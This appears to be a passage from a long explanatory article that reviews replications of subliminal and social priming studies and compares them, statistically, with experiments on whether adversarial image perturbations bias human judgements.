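In 2015 the BBC repeated the Lipton experiment with the audience at a recording of a radio science programme. As the psychologist Paul Marsden describes in *Kingsman*, audience members ate crisps to make them thirsty and then watched a clip from the spy drama *Spooks*. For half of them, the word "Lipton" flashed for 10 ms every five seconds. Everyone then chose between Lipton tea and a bottle of water.

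Among people who received the flashes, 46% chose Lipton, compared with 37% of those who did not. Marsden calls this a 24% jump, which is correct as a relative increase but makes a gap of 9 percentage points sound larger. The trial had only 98 people. If they were split evenly between the two groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in more than a third of such trials. After the organisers excluded people who strongly liked or disliked Lipton, they found no statistically significant effect.

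The BBC trial was too small to settle whether subliminal persuasion works, although an UnHerd article says the BBC "found nothing" and calls the 2006 study statistically suspect. The trial's result is compatible with both no effect and the 20-point effect that Strahan and colleagues reported. The BBC would have needed about 470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 46% and 37%.

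In a 2024 conference presentation, *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*, Huestegge reported a more careful attempt, made at the University of Würzburg. The first experiment varied how thirsty its 230 participants were and flashed either a well-known drink brand or a similar non-word. Some of the results suggested that the brand name might have influenced people's choices.

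Huestegge tested that hint in a second experiment with 146 people, under the conditions that should have favoured the effect most. All of them were in the high-thirst condition, and the procedure aimed to make them as thirsty as possible. The brand name had no effect on what they chose. If the two groups were equal in size, the experiment had about a 70% chance of detecting a 20-point difference like the one in the Strahan studies. The result is therefore evidence against an effect of that size, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

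Defenders of brand priming can reasonably argue that different drinks, habits and levels of thirst may explain the conflicting results, since the theory never predicted that the flashes would work on everyone. But it did predict an effect on thirsty people who chose immediately, and Huestegge's second experiment tested thirsty people. Defenders who add further conditions need to name them before the next experiment, or no result could count against the theory.

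### Can a flashed word create a hidden attitude?

In a 2006 study, Robert Rydell and colleagues showed people a description of a man who behaved well and briefly flashed negative words alongside it. People said they liked him, but their scores on the Implicit Association Test suggested the opposite. In that test, people sort words and pictures with two keys, and researchers treat faster sorting as a sign that a person associates the items sharing a key. Psychologists took the result as strong evidence that people can form two conflicting attitudes, one from what they consciously learn and another from what they don't notice.

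An earlier study suggested that flashed words could turn people against someone they believed they liked, but Tobias Heycke and colleagues could not reproduce the result in 2018. *Of Two Minds* reports two further attempts with 593 people in four countries and three languages, using flashes between 13 and 27 ms. The researchers again found overwhelming evidence against a split between what people said and how they scored on a test of implicit attitudes.

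In these registered replications, as in Tal and Mudrik's arithmetic experiments, the researchers fixed their plan in advance, so they could not search the results afterwards for an analysis that worked. They also used several languages and exposure times, which makes it harder to blame the failure on one unsuitable set of words.

### Social priming usually involves visible cues

Social priming entered the debate about subliminal influence because its supporters also claimed that people could be influenced without knowing it. But its cues are usually visible, such as words in a puzzle or instructions to think about a type of person, so social priming is closer to unattributed influence, where people notice a cue but not its effect on them, than to subliminal perception.

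In the best-known example, from 1996, the psychologist John Bargh and two colleagues asked students to rearrange jumbled words into sentences. One group's words included several related to old age. The researchers then timed the students as they walked down a hallway and reported that this group walked more slowly. A second study in the same paper gave a similar result.

Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*, a critical review posted on a research blog in August 2026, reports that each study had just 30 participants. The effects were 1.04 and 0.79 in Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. On an IQ test, an effect of 1.04 would be a difference of nearly 16 points.

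In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in Belgium with more participants. Bargh's team had timed the walks by stopwatch, so Doyen's team used an objective measurement. They found no effect. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slower walking and others to expect faster walking. Participants who received the old-age words walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. The experimenters' own stopwatch timings followed their expectations even more closely.

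Doyen's second experiment showed that an experimenter's expectations could produce Bargh's 1996 result, but not that they had done so in the original study. Bargh replied that the person who ran his study did not know the hypothesis or which words each student had received, and neither did the person timing the walks. If he was right, experimenter expectations are a poor explanation for his original findings, but that would not explain why Doyen's first experiment failed to reproduce them.

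Bargh offered several explanations for the failed replication. He argued that the instructions had drawn people's attention to walking and that 30 sentences about old age were too many, which could have made people aware of the theme. When Doyen's team asked, some participants could identify the theme, but nearly all said they had noticed no link with their walking. Bargh also suggested that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. However, Doyen's team had chosen the words after asking 80 people what they associated with old age, while Bargh's team had not checked whether their own students associated it with slowness.

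### How weak results built a strong reputation

Bargh's main defence was that other researchers had repeated the effect many times. Replication Index re-examined the earlier papers and compared people given old-age words with people given neutral ones.

| Year of paper | Effect of old-age words (Cohen's d) | What the paper emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 (Bargh and colleagues) | 1.04 and 0.79 | Old-age words slow people down |
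| 1998 | 0.25 and 0.29 | People walk faster after judging a particular old person |
| 2002 | 0.57 and 0.54 | The effect occurs in highly self-conscious people |
| 2006 | 0.23 | Words about youth make people faster |
| 2008 | −0.05 | The effect depends on the rule for stopping a task |
| 2011 | 0.70 | The effect replicates |

In the papers from 1998 to 2008, none of the simple comparisons between old-age words and neutral words was statistically significant. Each paper still appeared to support priming because it reported some other significant result. The 1998 paper described the failure of ordinary old-age words to slow people down significantly as "somewhat surprising" and suggested that a judgement task before the walk had eliminated the effect.

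A condition that changes the size of an effect is called a moderator. Some moderators are real, and thirst may be one. The danger comes when researchers look for moderators after seeing that the main effect has failed. They can compare men with women, anxious people with calm ones, or people who noticed the theme with people who did not. Suppose that a prime does nothing and a researcher tries five independent comparisons, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The chance that at least one will appear significant is:

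1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23, or 23%

The same calculation applies to other kinds of flexible analysis, such as trying several outcomes or several rules for excluding participants. A researcher who does this may sincerely believe that the successful analysis was the right one all along. Readers see only that analysis and cannot tell how many others the researcher tried.

Small samples make the surviving results look impressive. With two equal groups of n people, the usual significance test calculates:

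t = d × √(n / 2)

With groups of 15, as in Bargh's studies, t must reach about 2.05 for a significant result, so d must be at least 0.75. If the true effect were 0.2, a study of that size could reach significance only if chance nearly quadrupled the effect. Journals that prefer significant findings would then publish only the exaggerated estimates. Readers might take these large effects as evidence that small samples were adequate, when the small samples had caused the exaggeration.

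Failed replications were also hard to count. In 2012 the psychologist Matthew Lieberman wrote that several researchers, including members of his own laboratory, had failed to reproduce the walking effect but had not published their results. He said these results were hard to interpret because they had not been peer-reviewed. That caution is fair for any single study, but if journals rarely publish failures, waiting for peer review will leave most of them out of the record.

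Replication Index combined 15 tests of old-age words up to 2012, including those of the walking effect, and tried to correct for missing studies. The estimated effect was 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If 0.42 were the true effect, a study with 30 participants would have about a 20% chance of a significant result, and two such studies would both be significant about 4% of the time. Bargh's two results could have been lucky, or something specific to his procedure could have increased the effect. The evidence in 2012 was too imprecise to tell whether old-age words had a large effect, a small one or none.

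The psychologist Daniel Kahneman featured priming prominently in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In 2012 he urged Bargh and other leading researchers to settle the question with rigorous replications. The joint project never happened, but with 400 participants it would have had about a 98% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.4. When a journalist later asked Bargh why he did not repeat his own experiment, he said, "I don't think anyone would believe me." He also did not want to ask graduate students worried about finding jobs to work on stigmatised research.

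### Professors, hooligans and 70 replications

In another famous study, published in 1998, Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg claimed that priming people openly, rather than subliminally, could improve their performance on a general knowledge quiz. Participants primed with the idea of a professor scored 13% better than those primed with football hooligans.

In the 2018 *Registered Replication Report*, O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues repeated the experiment at universities on several continents. Dijksterhuis supplied materials and helped ensure that the protocol was accurate, so critics could not easily dismiss the replication as careless. Across the laboratories, people primed with professors did almost no better than people primed with hooligans.

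In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings, counting only attempts to follow the original procedure as exactly as possible. The effect was smaller than in the original study in 94% of the replications, and only 17% produced a statistically significant result in the original direction.

The successes all came from teams that included at least one author of the original paper.

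| Who ran the replication | Number | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team with an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

None of the 52 independent attempts was significant in the original direction, which is close to the one or two expected by chance if the effects did not exist. The average effect is more informative, because its 95% confidence interval, from −0.03 to 0.03, excludes even an average effect that psychologists would consider small.

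The psychologist Joseph Cesario has argued that priming is highly sensitive to context, and that researchers do not yet know all the conditions it needs. Defenders of priming use this to explain why original authors and independent teams get different results, since an original author may recognise the right conditions without being able to write them down. On this view, a failed replication shows only that something in the situation was different, not that the first result was false.

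Daniel Simons, another psychologist, replied that a finding has little value if only one team can produce it under conditions nobody can specify. Mac Giolla and colleagues agree. Original authors may know more about the procedure, but they also have a stronger interest in seeing it succeed, and comparing teams cannot separate these explanations. To separate them, an original author could state the necessary conditions in advance and an independent team could test them.

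Other defenders cite a large 2023 review by Dai and colleagues, which combined published priming studies and concluded that the effect was real even after several corrections for publication bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues object that no correction can reliably undo the effects of selective publication and flexible analysis when nobody knows how common they were. According to Replication Index, the preregistered studies in the Dai review had an average effect of just 0.02. Those studies are a better guide because the researchers committed to an analysis before seeing the results.

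Mac Giolla and colleagues excluded studies that tested only whether a prime makes a related idea easier to process, so their results are not evidence against semantic priming.

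## Are adversarial images a kind of subliminal priming?

Adversarial images are not subliminal priming in the strict sense. A subliminal prime is a separate stimulus that the viewer does not notice, while an adversarial perturbation is part of the picture the viewer is judging and is often visible. In both cases, people rarely realise that anything has influenced them. Whether the two are the same kind of influence depends on exactly what people fail to notice, and researchers have measured very little of this for adversarial images.

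In "subliminal learning", one language model picks up another's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. This is a different phenomenon and involves no human viewer.

### Presence, meaning and effect

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson distinguished several ways people can be unaware of what causes their behaviour. As Doyen and colleagues explain, people may not know that a stimulus was there, that they responded to it, or that it affected their response.

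The division is slightly different for hidden words and pictures, where a person can miss the presence of a stimulus, its meaning or its effect. For example, in 2010 Chen-Bo Zhong and Sanford DeVoe flashed fast-food logos for 12 ms and reported that the logos made people more impatient, judging by how long they took to read a passage. When asked what they had seen in the flashes, all the participants described blocks of colour with no meaningful pattern. If that was accurate, they noticed the flashes but not the logos. Doyen and colleagues object that Zhong and DeVoe did not test this systematically.

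| Stimulus | Do people notice it? | Do they recognise its meaning? | Do they notice an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked primes | Usually not, though they may see a flicker | Usually not, though they may guess it better than chance | Usually not |
| Words embedded in photographs (Vokey and Read) | Not until somebody points them out | Yes, once somebody points them out | The researchers found no effect on memory |
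| Visible social primes, such as words about old age | Yes | Yes for each word, sometimes for the theme | Nearly all say no, and independent replications found no effect |
| Adversarial perturbations of 2018 (ε = 32 or 40) | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adversarial perturbations of 2023 (ε = 2 to 16) | Probably not at ε = 2, but more often as ε rises | A little, if asked directly | Typically not, since their choices feel arbitrary |

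Elsayed and colleagues meant the perturbations in their 2018 study to be noticeable on the screen. They used a mask to cut short people's view of the whole picture rather than to hide a prime.

It is less clear whether the smaller perturbations of 2023 were subliminal. The best guide is a survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), in which 330 people had to spot altered photographs of birds. They did poorly when ε was 1 or 2, but identified most of the altered pictures at ε = 4 and more than 80% at ε = 8. They had seen examples and knew what to look for, so someone asked only about cats would probably notice less. The survey used different pictures and attacks from the 2023 experiments, and it did not measure whether the alterations biased anyone.

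### Perturbations that people cannot detect

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, used something closer to a subliminal stimulus. They recorded from neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps recognise objects. They fitted a neural network to the recordings, used it to design perturbations that would change the neurons' responses, and refined the network over six days.

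Guo and colleagues limited the overall size of each perturbation rather than the change to each pixel value. If spread evenly over a picture, their smallest perturbation would change each pixel value by about two-thirds of a unit on the scale from 0 to 255. They showed people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether the pictures were identical. People detected this perturbation with 51% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Yet the monkey's neurons responded measurably to perturbations of the same size.

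This suggests that the visual system can register a perturbation that people cannot detect, but the evidence combines human judgements with the responses of monkey neurons. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the undetected perturbations changed anyone's choices. They suggest that a later process in the brain may correct the disturbance before it affects an animal's behaviour.

Two studies leave it uncertain how adversarial perturbations affect the human brain. In the brain-scanning study *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), adversarial noise did not change how people categorised pictures, but it may have affected activity in the early visual cortex differently from ordinary noise. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) designed perturbations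 that were too faint for people to detect in a pilot test. The perturbations sharply changed the responses predicted by models of the human brain, but the researchers say the effect on real brain responses is unknown.

### Does it matter whether people notice the stimulus?

Some psychologists think researchers should focus less on whether people notice a stimulus and more on whether they notice its effect. *Human Unconscious Processes In Situ* argues that unawareness of the effect is more relevant to everyday behaviour. *Definitely maybe* adds that using stimuli they don't consciously perceive is only a part, perhaps a small one, of what people can do without awareness.

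On this view, the 2023 results could count as unconscious influence even if every participant saw the perturbations. The view also fits concerns about manipulation, because a viewer who sees grain in a photograph but doesn't know it matters has little reason to guard against it.

Stafford (2014), in *The perspectival shift*, argues that failing to report an influence does not show that it was unconscious. Nobody can list every factor in a decision, and people may leave one out because it was minor or because they think it shouldn't have mattered. He gives Bargh's 1996 study of old-age words as an example. To check awareness, Bargh's team questioned 19 other people, of whom only nine or ten would have received the old-age words. As far as Stafford could tell, nobody asked them directly whether the words would affect how fast they walked.

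Stafford also warns against using a difference between group averages to explain individual decisions. A prime may make people slightly faster at calling a word "good", but they may still know why they call it good.

Both objections apply to adversarial images. At ε = 2, people chose in the predicted direction on 52% of trials, a result that could have come from changing only about one choice in fifty. A participant who said the choices felt arbitrary would then have been right about nearly all of them. The bias is real, but that participant's report is poor evidence of a hidden process.

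### How the 2023 researchers compared their results with priming

Veerabadran and colleagues compare their own results to priming. They write that the priming literature has long suggested that things in the environment can influence people who can't identify the cause, and they cite a 2016 paper by Bargh on the difference between being aware of a prime and being aware of its influence. Their comparison is therefore with influence that people can't trace to its source, not specifically with masked words.

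They name two differences from most earlier work. A viewer may mistake the perturbation for noise, and an attacker can use a neural network to tailor it automatically to produce a chosen effect. They consider the second difference more important.

People can mistake adversarial perturbations for noise, and they also overlooked the words embedded in Vokey and Read's photographs. But a viewer who knows where to look can read an embedded word, and may still see nothing meaningful in a perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues note that people found no meaningful structure in the famous panda perturbation even after magnification. Some other perturbations do contain visible edges that suggest the target class.

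Experimenters also aim masked primes at a chosen effect. Karremans and colleagues flashed "Lipton Ice" to make people choose it, and a masked 9 biases people towards pressing the key for "larger". But the experimenters had to use a word or number whose meaning people already knew. An optimiser can produce a different pattern for every photograph, and nobody needs to understand why it works. So far, the Google researchers have shown this effect only for kinds of objects and animals. They say it is still unknown whether an attack could make a face look more trustworthy.

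The relevance of the question people are asked may be a more important difference than either of these. In a priming experiment, the prime is irrelevant to the question, whereas in the 2023 experiments the question "Which image looks more cat-like?" was about what the program had changed. If one omelette contains faint edges that resemble ears, choosing it is a reasonable answer, and arguably the correct one.

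Priming researchers test for unconscious influence by comparing people's direct answers about a prime with an indirect measure of its effect, such as response speed. The 2023 paired-picture experiments used only a direct question. They show that people have a little information about the target class when asked about it, but not that the perturbation would affect them otherwise. The 2018 error rates are closer to an indirect measure, because people were trying to name the photograph and the perturbation worked against the right answer.

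### Do people see a cat or only guess "cat"?

Psychologists who studied masked numbers had to ask whether people understood a masked 4 or had simply practised pressing a key for it. The same doubt applies to the 2018 experiment, because each button stood for one class throughout a session and some people completed hundreds of trials. After sorting enough cats, a person might press the "cat" button in response to a few cat-like edges without seeing a cat.

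The response times fit this explanation but do not prove it. When neither answer was correct, people's bias towards the attacker's class was statistically significant in their fast responses but not in their slow ones. Greater confidence could explain this, but so could a practised key press that people overrode when they took longer.

Practised key presses do not explain the 2023 results well, because the two keys stood for the left and right pictures rather than for classes. People must have used something in the pictures, though it need not have looked like a whole cat. A perturbation might work through a curve or a patch of fur-like texture, just as fragments of practised words could act as masked primes.

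The choice rates alone cannot settle what people saw. Suppose that people clearly see which picture is more cat-like on a share p of trials and guess on the rest. They will then agree with the network at this rate:

agreement = p + (1 − p) / 2

An agreement rate of 52% gives p = 0.04, so people would need to see the difference on only one trial in 25. For 57%, the highest average in the paired experiments, p is 0.14. But the perturbation could produce the same rates by slightly biasing every guess, without the picture ever looking like a cat. Elsayed and Mozer seem to favour this second explanation. They write that people use signals too weak to produce confidence or awareness, and that brain activity may supply "a hint of cat" while the person sees a vase of flowers.

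Stronger perturbations can change what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) created perturbations using networks trained to resist attacks. People saw each picture for 200 ms without a mask, then chose from nine kinds of animal. With the largest perturbations, they chose the attacker's target about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The correct animal was among the nine choices, so a slight bias in guessing could not have produced this result.

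These perturbations were far from subliminal. Spread evenly, they would change each pixel value by about 20 units, and people reported the target class because they could apparently see features of it. Perturbations from an ordinary network had no targeted effect in this task, which agrees with the 2023 Google finding that people made few errors when naming a single adversarial picture. In both cases people could use the original photograph to choose an answer, whereas people comparing two perturbed pictures of an omelette have little besides the perturbations to base a choice on.

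A network can resist adversarial attacks and still categorise pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks confidently disagreed, and showed them to 60 people. On pictures designed to make a network disagree with another, it predicted a person's choice only about half the time, no better than chance. The majority view of other participants predicted that choice about 86% of the time. Researchers therefore need to ask people what a perturbation looks like, even if a robust network is certain.

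### A test of what people notice

One way to settle these questions would be to measure detection, recognition and bias in the same people with the same perturbed pictures. The bias task should come first, because people would learn from the other two tasks that the pictures contained something unusual.

Researchers could measure bias by showing participants a photograph of an omelette perturbed towards "cat" or "truck", followed by a clear photograph of a cat or a truck. They would ask participants to classify the second photograph as quickly as possible. If participants were faster or more accurate when the perturbation matched the second photograph, the perturbation would be acting as a prime, even though participants were never asked about it.

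To test recognition, the researchers could ask participants which of two perturbed omelettes looks more like a cat, as in the 2023 experiments. Participants would also say whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing, as in Reznik and colleagues' study. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) instead adds a "Cannot tell" button so that lucky guesses do not count as recognition. But cautious people might press that button even when they had some information. A forced choice followed by a confidence rating would keep that information.

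To test detection, researchers could adapt Guo and colleagues' task, in which people say whether two pictures are identical. The pictures should differ on half the trials, so that someone who always gives the same answer scores 50%.

All three tasks would need many trials. An 80% chance of distinguishing 52% accuracy from 50% requires about 4,900 trials in total, and somewhat more if people differ in sensitivity.

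| Detection | Recognition | Bias | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| At chance | At chance | Present | The perturbation is subliminal by the objective standard and works much like a masked prime |
| Above chance | At chance | Present | People can see the alteration but miss its meaning, as they may have done with the flashed logos |
| Above chance | Above chance | Present | People weakly perceive the target class, and the influence is unattributed if they do not connect it with their responses |
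| At chance or above | Above chance | Absent | People can use the perturbation when asked about it, but it does not affect the next response |
| At chance | Above chance | Present or absent | The detection test was probably not sensitive enough |

People in the 2023 experiments did slightly better than chance on the recognition question at ε = 2, so recognition at chance looks unlikely for those pictures, and the confidence ratings would matter most. If people chose the predicted picture more than half the time even when they said they were guessing, the target class would be below the subjective threshold but above the objective one. If they did so only when they felt certain or hesitant, they would occasionally be seeing something cat-like.

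A follow-up could test whether people can resist the effect once they know about it. Doyen and colleagues describe a method by the psychologist Larry Jacoby in which people memorise a list of words and then complete the beginnings of words without using any word on the list. If they still use listed words, the list has influenced them against their intentions. Researchers could tell people which class a perturbation favours, ask them to ignore the perturbation when sorting the next photograph, and check whether the bias remains.

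## How do the effects compare in size and reliability?

On a common scale, subtle adversarial images affect people about as much as masked digits do, or less. The statistical evidence for the adversarial effect is much stronger than the evidence for subliminal advertising, mainly because each participant in the adversarial experiments made dozens of choices instead of one. But no team outside Google appears to have directly replicated these experiments, and many priming findings failed when outside teams tried to replicate them.

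| Finding | Task | Sample | Size | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked digits, from Meyen and colleagues | Sort a number as above or below 5 | 24 people, 256 trials each | 12 ms faster when prime and target agree | Yes, this was a repeat of a 1998 experiment |
| Masked thirst words (2002) | Divide coupons between two drinks | 35, 69 and 57 people, one decision each | 70% against 50% preferred the thirst-quenching drink | Related tests with brand names conflict |
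| Masked brand name, from Huestegge | Choose a drink | 146 people, one choice each | No effect found | This was the independent test |
| Visible old-age words (1996) | Walk down a hallway | Two studies of 30 people | d = 1.04 and 0.79 | Failed in 2012 |
| Social priming, from Mac Giolla and colleagues | Various | 52 independent replications | Average d = 0.002 | None significant in the original direction |
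| Brief adversarial pictures, ε = 32, from Elsayed and colleagues | Name a picture shown for 63 or 71 ms | 38 people, 140 to 950 trials each | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations | No direct attempt known |
| Adversarial pairs, ε = 2, from Veerabadran and colleagues | Pick the picture that looks more like a named class | 389 people, about 24 trials each | 52%, against 50% by chance | No direct attempt known |
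| The same experiment, all values of ε | As above | 389 people, 96 trials each | 55% to 57% | No direct attempt known |
| Perturbations from robust networks, from Gaziv and colleagues | Choose among nine kinds of animal | 119 people | About 60% chose the target, against 11% by chance | No direct attempt known |

### Why the sizes cannot simply be ranked

The fourth column mixes three kinds of measurement. A 12 ms effect is about 3% of a 450 ms response, but it cannot be converted into a number of people who would choose a different drink.

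The share of choices affected depends on what else could guide the choice. So a perturbation that influences which of two omelette pictures people choose rarely makes anyone misname a single picture.

Cohen's d has no units, but researchers can calculate it with any of several standard deviations, so two values may not be comparable. Veerabadran and colleagues report a d of 0.66 for the brief adversarial pictures and 0.45 for the version without a time limit. The test statistics in the paper imply that most of this difference comes from using two different formulas. The formula behind the 0.45 would give 0.47 for the brief pictures.

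### Converting choices into d′

The measure d′ is a better common scale for choices because it describes how well a single response distinguishes two stimuli. For picture pairs, the conversion is:

d′ = √2 × z(proportion)

Suppose the viewer forms an impression of how cat-like each picture is, with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 1, and picks the picture with the stronger impression. The noise in the difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of √2. Multiplying the z-score of the choice rate by √2 therefore gives the distance between the two pictures in units of the noise for a single picture.

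| Choices in the predicted direction | z | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 52% (people, ε = 2) | 0.050 | 0.07 |
| 57% (people, upper end of the average over all ε) | 0.176 | 0.25 |
| 85.3% (a network not used in the optimisation, ε = 2) | 1.049 | 1.48 |

At ε = 2, the network's d′ is about twenty times people's. The comparison is loose because a network gives the same answer every time it is given the same pair, so its d′ reflects only differences between pictures. A person's d′ also reflects wavering and inattention.

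The middle row matches the d′ of 0.25 that Meyen and colleagues calculated from response times to masked digits, so the two effects are similar in strength per response. However, the people sorting digits were not asked about the prime.

### How a two-point shift can be highly significant

In the paired-picture experiments, a bias of about two percentage points at ε = 2 gave p-values of 0.002 or less after correction for multiple tests. Cohen's d was between 0.18 and 0.20. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, but the value here depends as much on the number of trials as on the pictures.

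Veerabadran and colleagues first averaged each person's choices, then compared those averages with 50%. If each person judged 24 pairs at ε = 2, guessing alone would spread the averages with a standard deviation of:

0.5 / √24 = 0.102, or 10.2 percentage points

A shift of 2 points divided by a spread of 10.2 gives a d of 0.20. If everyone had the same underlying bias, using 96 trials per person would halve the spread and raise d to about 0.39, without making the pictures look any more like cats.

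The p-value also depends on the number of people, because the test statistic is d × √n. With a d of 0.18 and 389 people, the statistic is about 3.5, which would rarely happen by chance.

The values of d for adversarial images and social priming are not comparable. In the experiment that compared two kinds of network, people preferred one kind of perturbation on 60% to 63% of trials, and d was 0.91. That value reflects a modest preference that many people shared. The old-age words supposedly had an effect of 1.04 on a single walk down a hallway, which would be a dramatic change in one action.

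A small average effect can leave many individuals apparently unaffected. In the 2018 experiment, 22 of 35 people who sorted cats and dogs were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones, as were 16 of 24 who sorted spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 who sorted vegetables. About a third of the results showed no such drop, which could be due to noise or to real differences between people.

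### How many trials does it take?

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. To have 80% power to tell 52% from 50%, using the usual two-sided 5% test, researchers need this many independent trials:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02]² ≈ 4,900

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result must lie from chance to be significant. Adding 0.84 gives enough trials for 80% of experiments to reach significance. Because the difference is squared, detecting 51% would take four times as many trials.

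Real trials are not independent. Some people are more sensitive than others, and some pictures work better than others, so a second answer from the same person or about the same picture adds less information than the first. If each person gives m answers and each picture receives k answers, the required number grows by roughly:

1 + (m − 1) × r₁ + (k − 1) × r₂

Here r₁ is the correlation between answers from the same person, and r₂ is the correlation between answers about the same picture. Veerabadran and colleagues report correlations across 1,536 picture pairs in each experiment. If the pairs were split equally across ε levels, there were 384 at ε = 2, and about 24 people judged each one. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.01, the number of trials needed rises from 4,900 to about 7,200, which is fewer than the roughly 9,300 in Experiment 4. If both are 0.05, Experiment 4 would have needed about 16,000.

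The tests at ε = 2 treat the participants as a sample of people, but they do not treat the pictures as a sample of possible pictures. They are therefore better evidence about how other people would respond to the same pictures than about how people would respond to new ones. Gaziv and colleagues allowed for variation among both people and pictures when they calculated their margins of error.

Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the fooling images of Zhou and Firestone and showed how much the choice of images can matter. For 21 of the 48 images, people agreed with the network at or below the chance rate. A few images, including one that plainly looked like a chain-link fence, produced much of the overall agreement. Veerabadran and colleagues found no such dependence on a few images in their Experiment 4, and reported that some images influenced separate groups of participants.

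### What small brand-priming studies could detect

A typical brand-priming study compares two groups of people, and each person makes one choice. The table gives the true difference between groups that each study would have needed for 80% power if the groups were equal in size and half the control group chose the brand.

| Study | People | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| First persuasion study with thirst words | 35 | About 41 points |
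| BBC test with Lipton tea | 98 | About 27 points |
| Huestegge's second experiment | 146 | About 22 points |

None of these studies could reliably detect an effect as small as the one at ε = 2. To tell 52% from 50% with one choice per person, researchers would need nearly 10,000 people in each group. A study of 140 people would have about a 6% chance of a significant result, barely above the 5% expected if the brand name had no effect.

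A rating carries more information than a single choice, but not enough to make small samples reliable. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* describes an online experiment in which 140 people rated how much they wanted to drink Red Bull. The average was 3.41 after a flashed "Red Bull" and 2.57 after the non-word "Lde Ublr" (p = 0.02), a d of about 0.39. If the true effect were 0.2, a study of this size would have had only about a 22% chance of detecting it, and any significant result would have overestimated it by at least two-thirds.

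Another weakness of the experiment was that participants used their own computers, so the researchers could not control exactly how long the words appeared. They removed people who reported seeing "Red Bull", but anyone who glimpsed it and said nothing would have stayed in the sample.

These calculations show that small studies could have found only large effects, so a mixture of significant and non-significant results is little evidence for or against a small one. The calculations therefore do not rule out brand priming.

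### Safeguards in the two literatures

Priming researchers adopted strict safeguards late, after prominent findings had failed to replicate. Mac Giolla and colleagues published their analysis plan and the code for their main tests before analysing the full data. Heycke's dissertation from Cologne lists a preregistered replication of a 2012 study by Verwijmeren and colleagues. Verwijmeren helped with the replication, and this kind of collaboration makes it harder for either side to dismiss an unwelcome result.

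Neither Google paper mentions a preregistered plan. Veerabadran and colleagues matched their sample size to earlier studies instead of doing a power calculation. Their rule for excluding inattentive participants was reasonable, but ideally they would have registered it in advance.

The adversarial-image experiments had stronger controls than most priming studies. Each person compared two versions of the same photograph, so differences between people could not be mistaken for an effect, and Experiment 4 ruled out a general preference for one picture. When Doyen and colleagues repeated the old-age study, an experimenter with a stopwatch could influence the result. That could not happen here because an online program showed the pictures and recorded the answers.

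Veerabadran and colleagues made their participants' responses public, so critics can check the analysis without running a new experiment. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data in this way. The Google researchers' *Author Correction* (2024) corrected picture credits and added missing references.

### Has anyone repeated the adversarial experiments?

As of late 2026, no outside team is known to have directly replicated the 2018 laboratory experiment or the 2023 paired-picture experiments, though several have tested related claims.

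In the closest work, Gaziv and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that an ordinary network's perturbations had no targeted effect. This is not a failed replication, because participants named single pictures instead of comparing pairs, and the researchers optimised against one network at a time instead of an ensemble.

The effects found with robust networks are large enough to detect without thousands of trials. At the highest strength emphasised in that work, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. The targeted effect persisted with photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the attacker's target 55% of the time. In follow-up experiments, the disruption changed little as viewing time rose from 100 to 800 ms. These results strongly support the general claim that optimised changes to images can alter what people report,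 but the changes were far larger than those at ε = 2.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that two networks classified differently, such as a figure between a 3 and a 7. They analysed 116,715 answers from 246 people. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. This well-powered study from outside Google shows that such images can influence people's answers, but the researchers created whole images instead of hiding small changes in photographs.

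Two papers report evidence from smaller perturbations, at ε = 8, but neither amounts to a controlled replication. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, examined 2,629 tiny photographs whose attacked versions had fooled a robust network. Human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. But there were only three raters, all members of the research team, and they saw the attacked versions first, so practice may have helped them with the originals. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal demonstration in which observers overwhelmingly called an altered image of a house a road.

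Reznik and colleagues offer a useful standard for future tests because they also measured how often participants agreed with each other. They tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to generate their pictures. On average, these networks agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Without a similar figure for the omelette pairs, nobody knows how much of the gap between 57% and 100% reflects human disagreement about an odd question.

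### Which lessons of the replication crisis apply?

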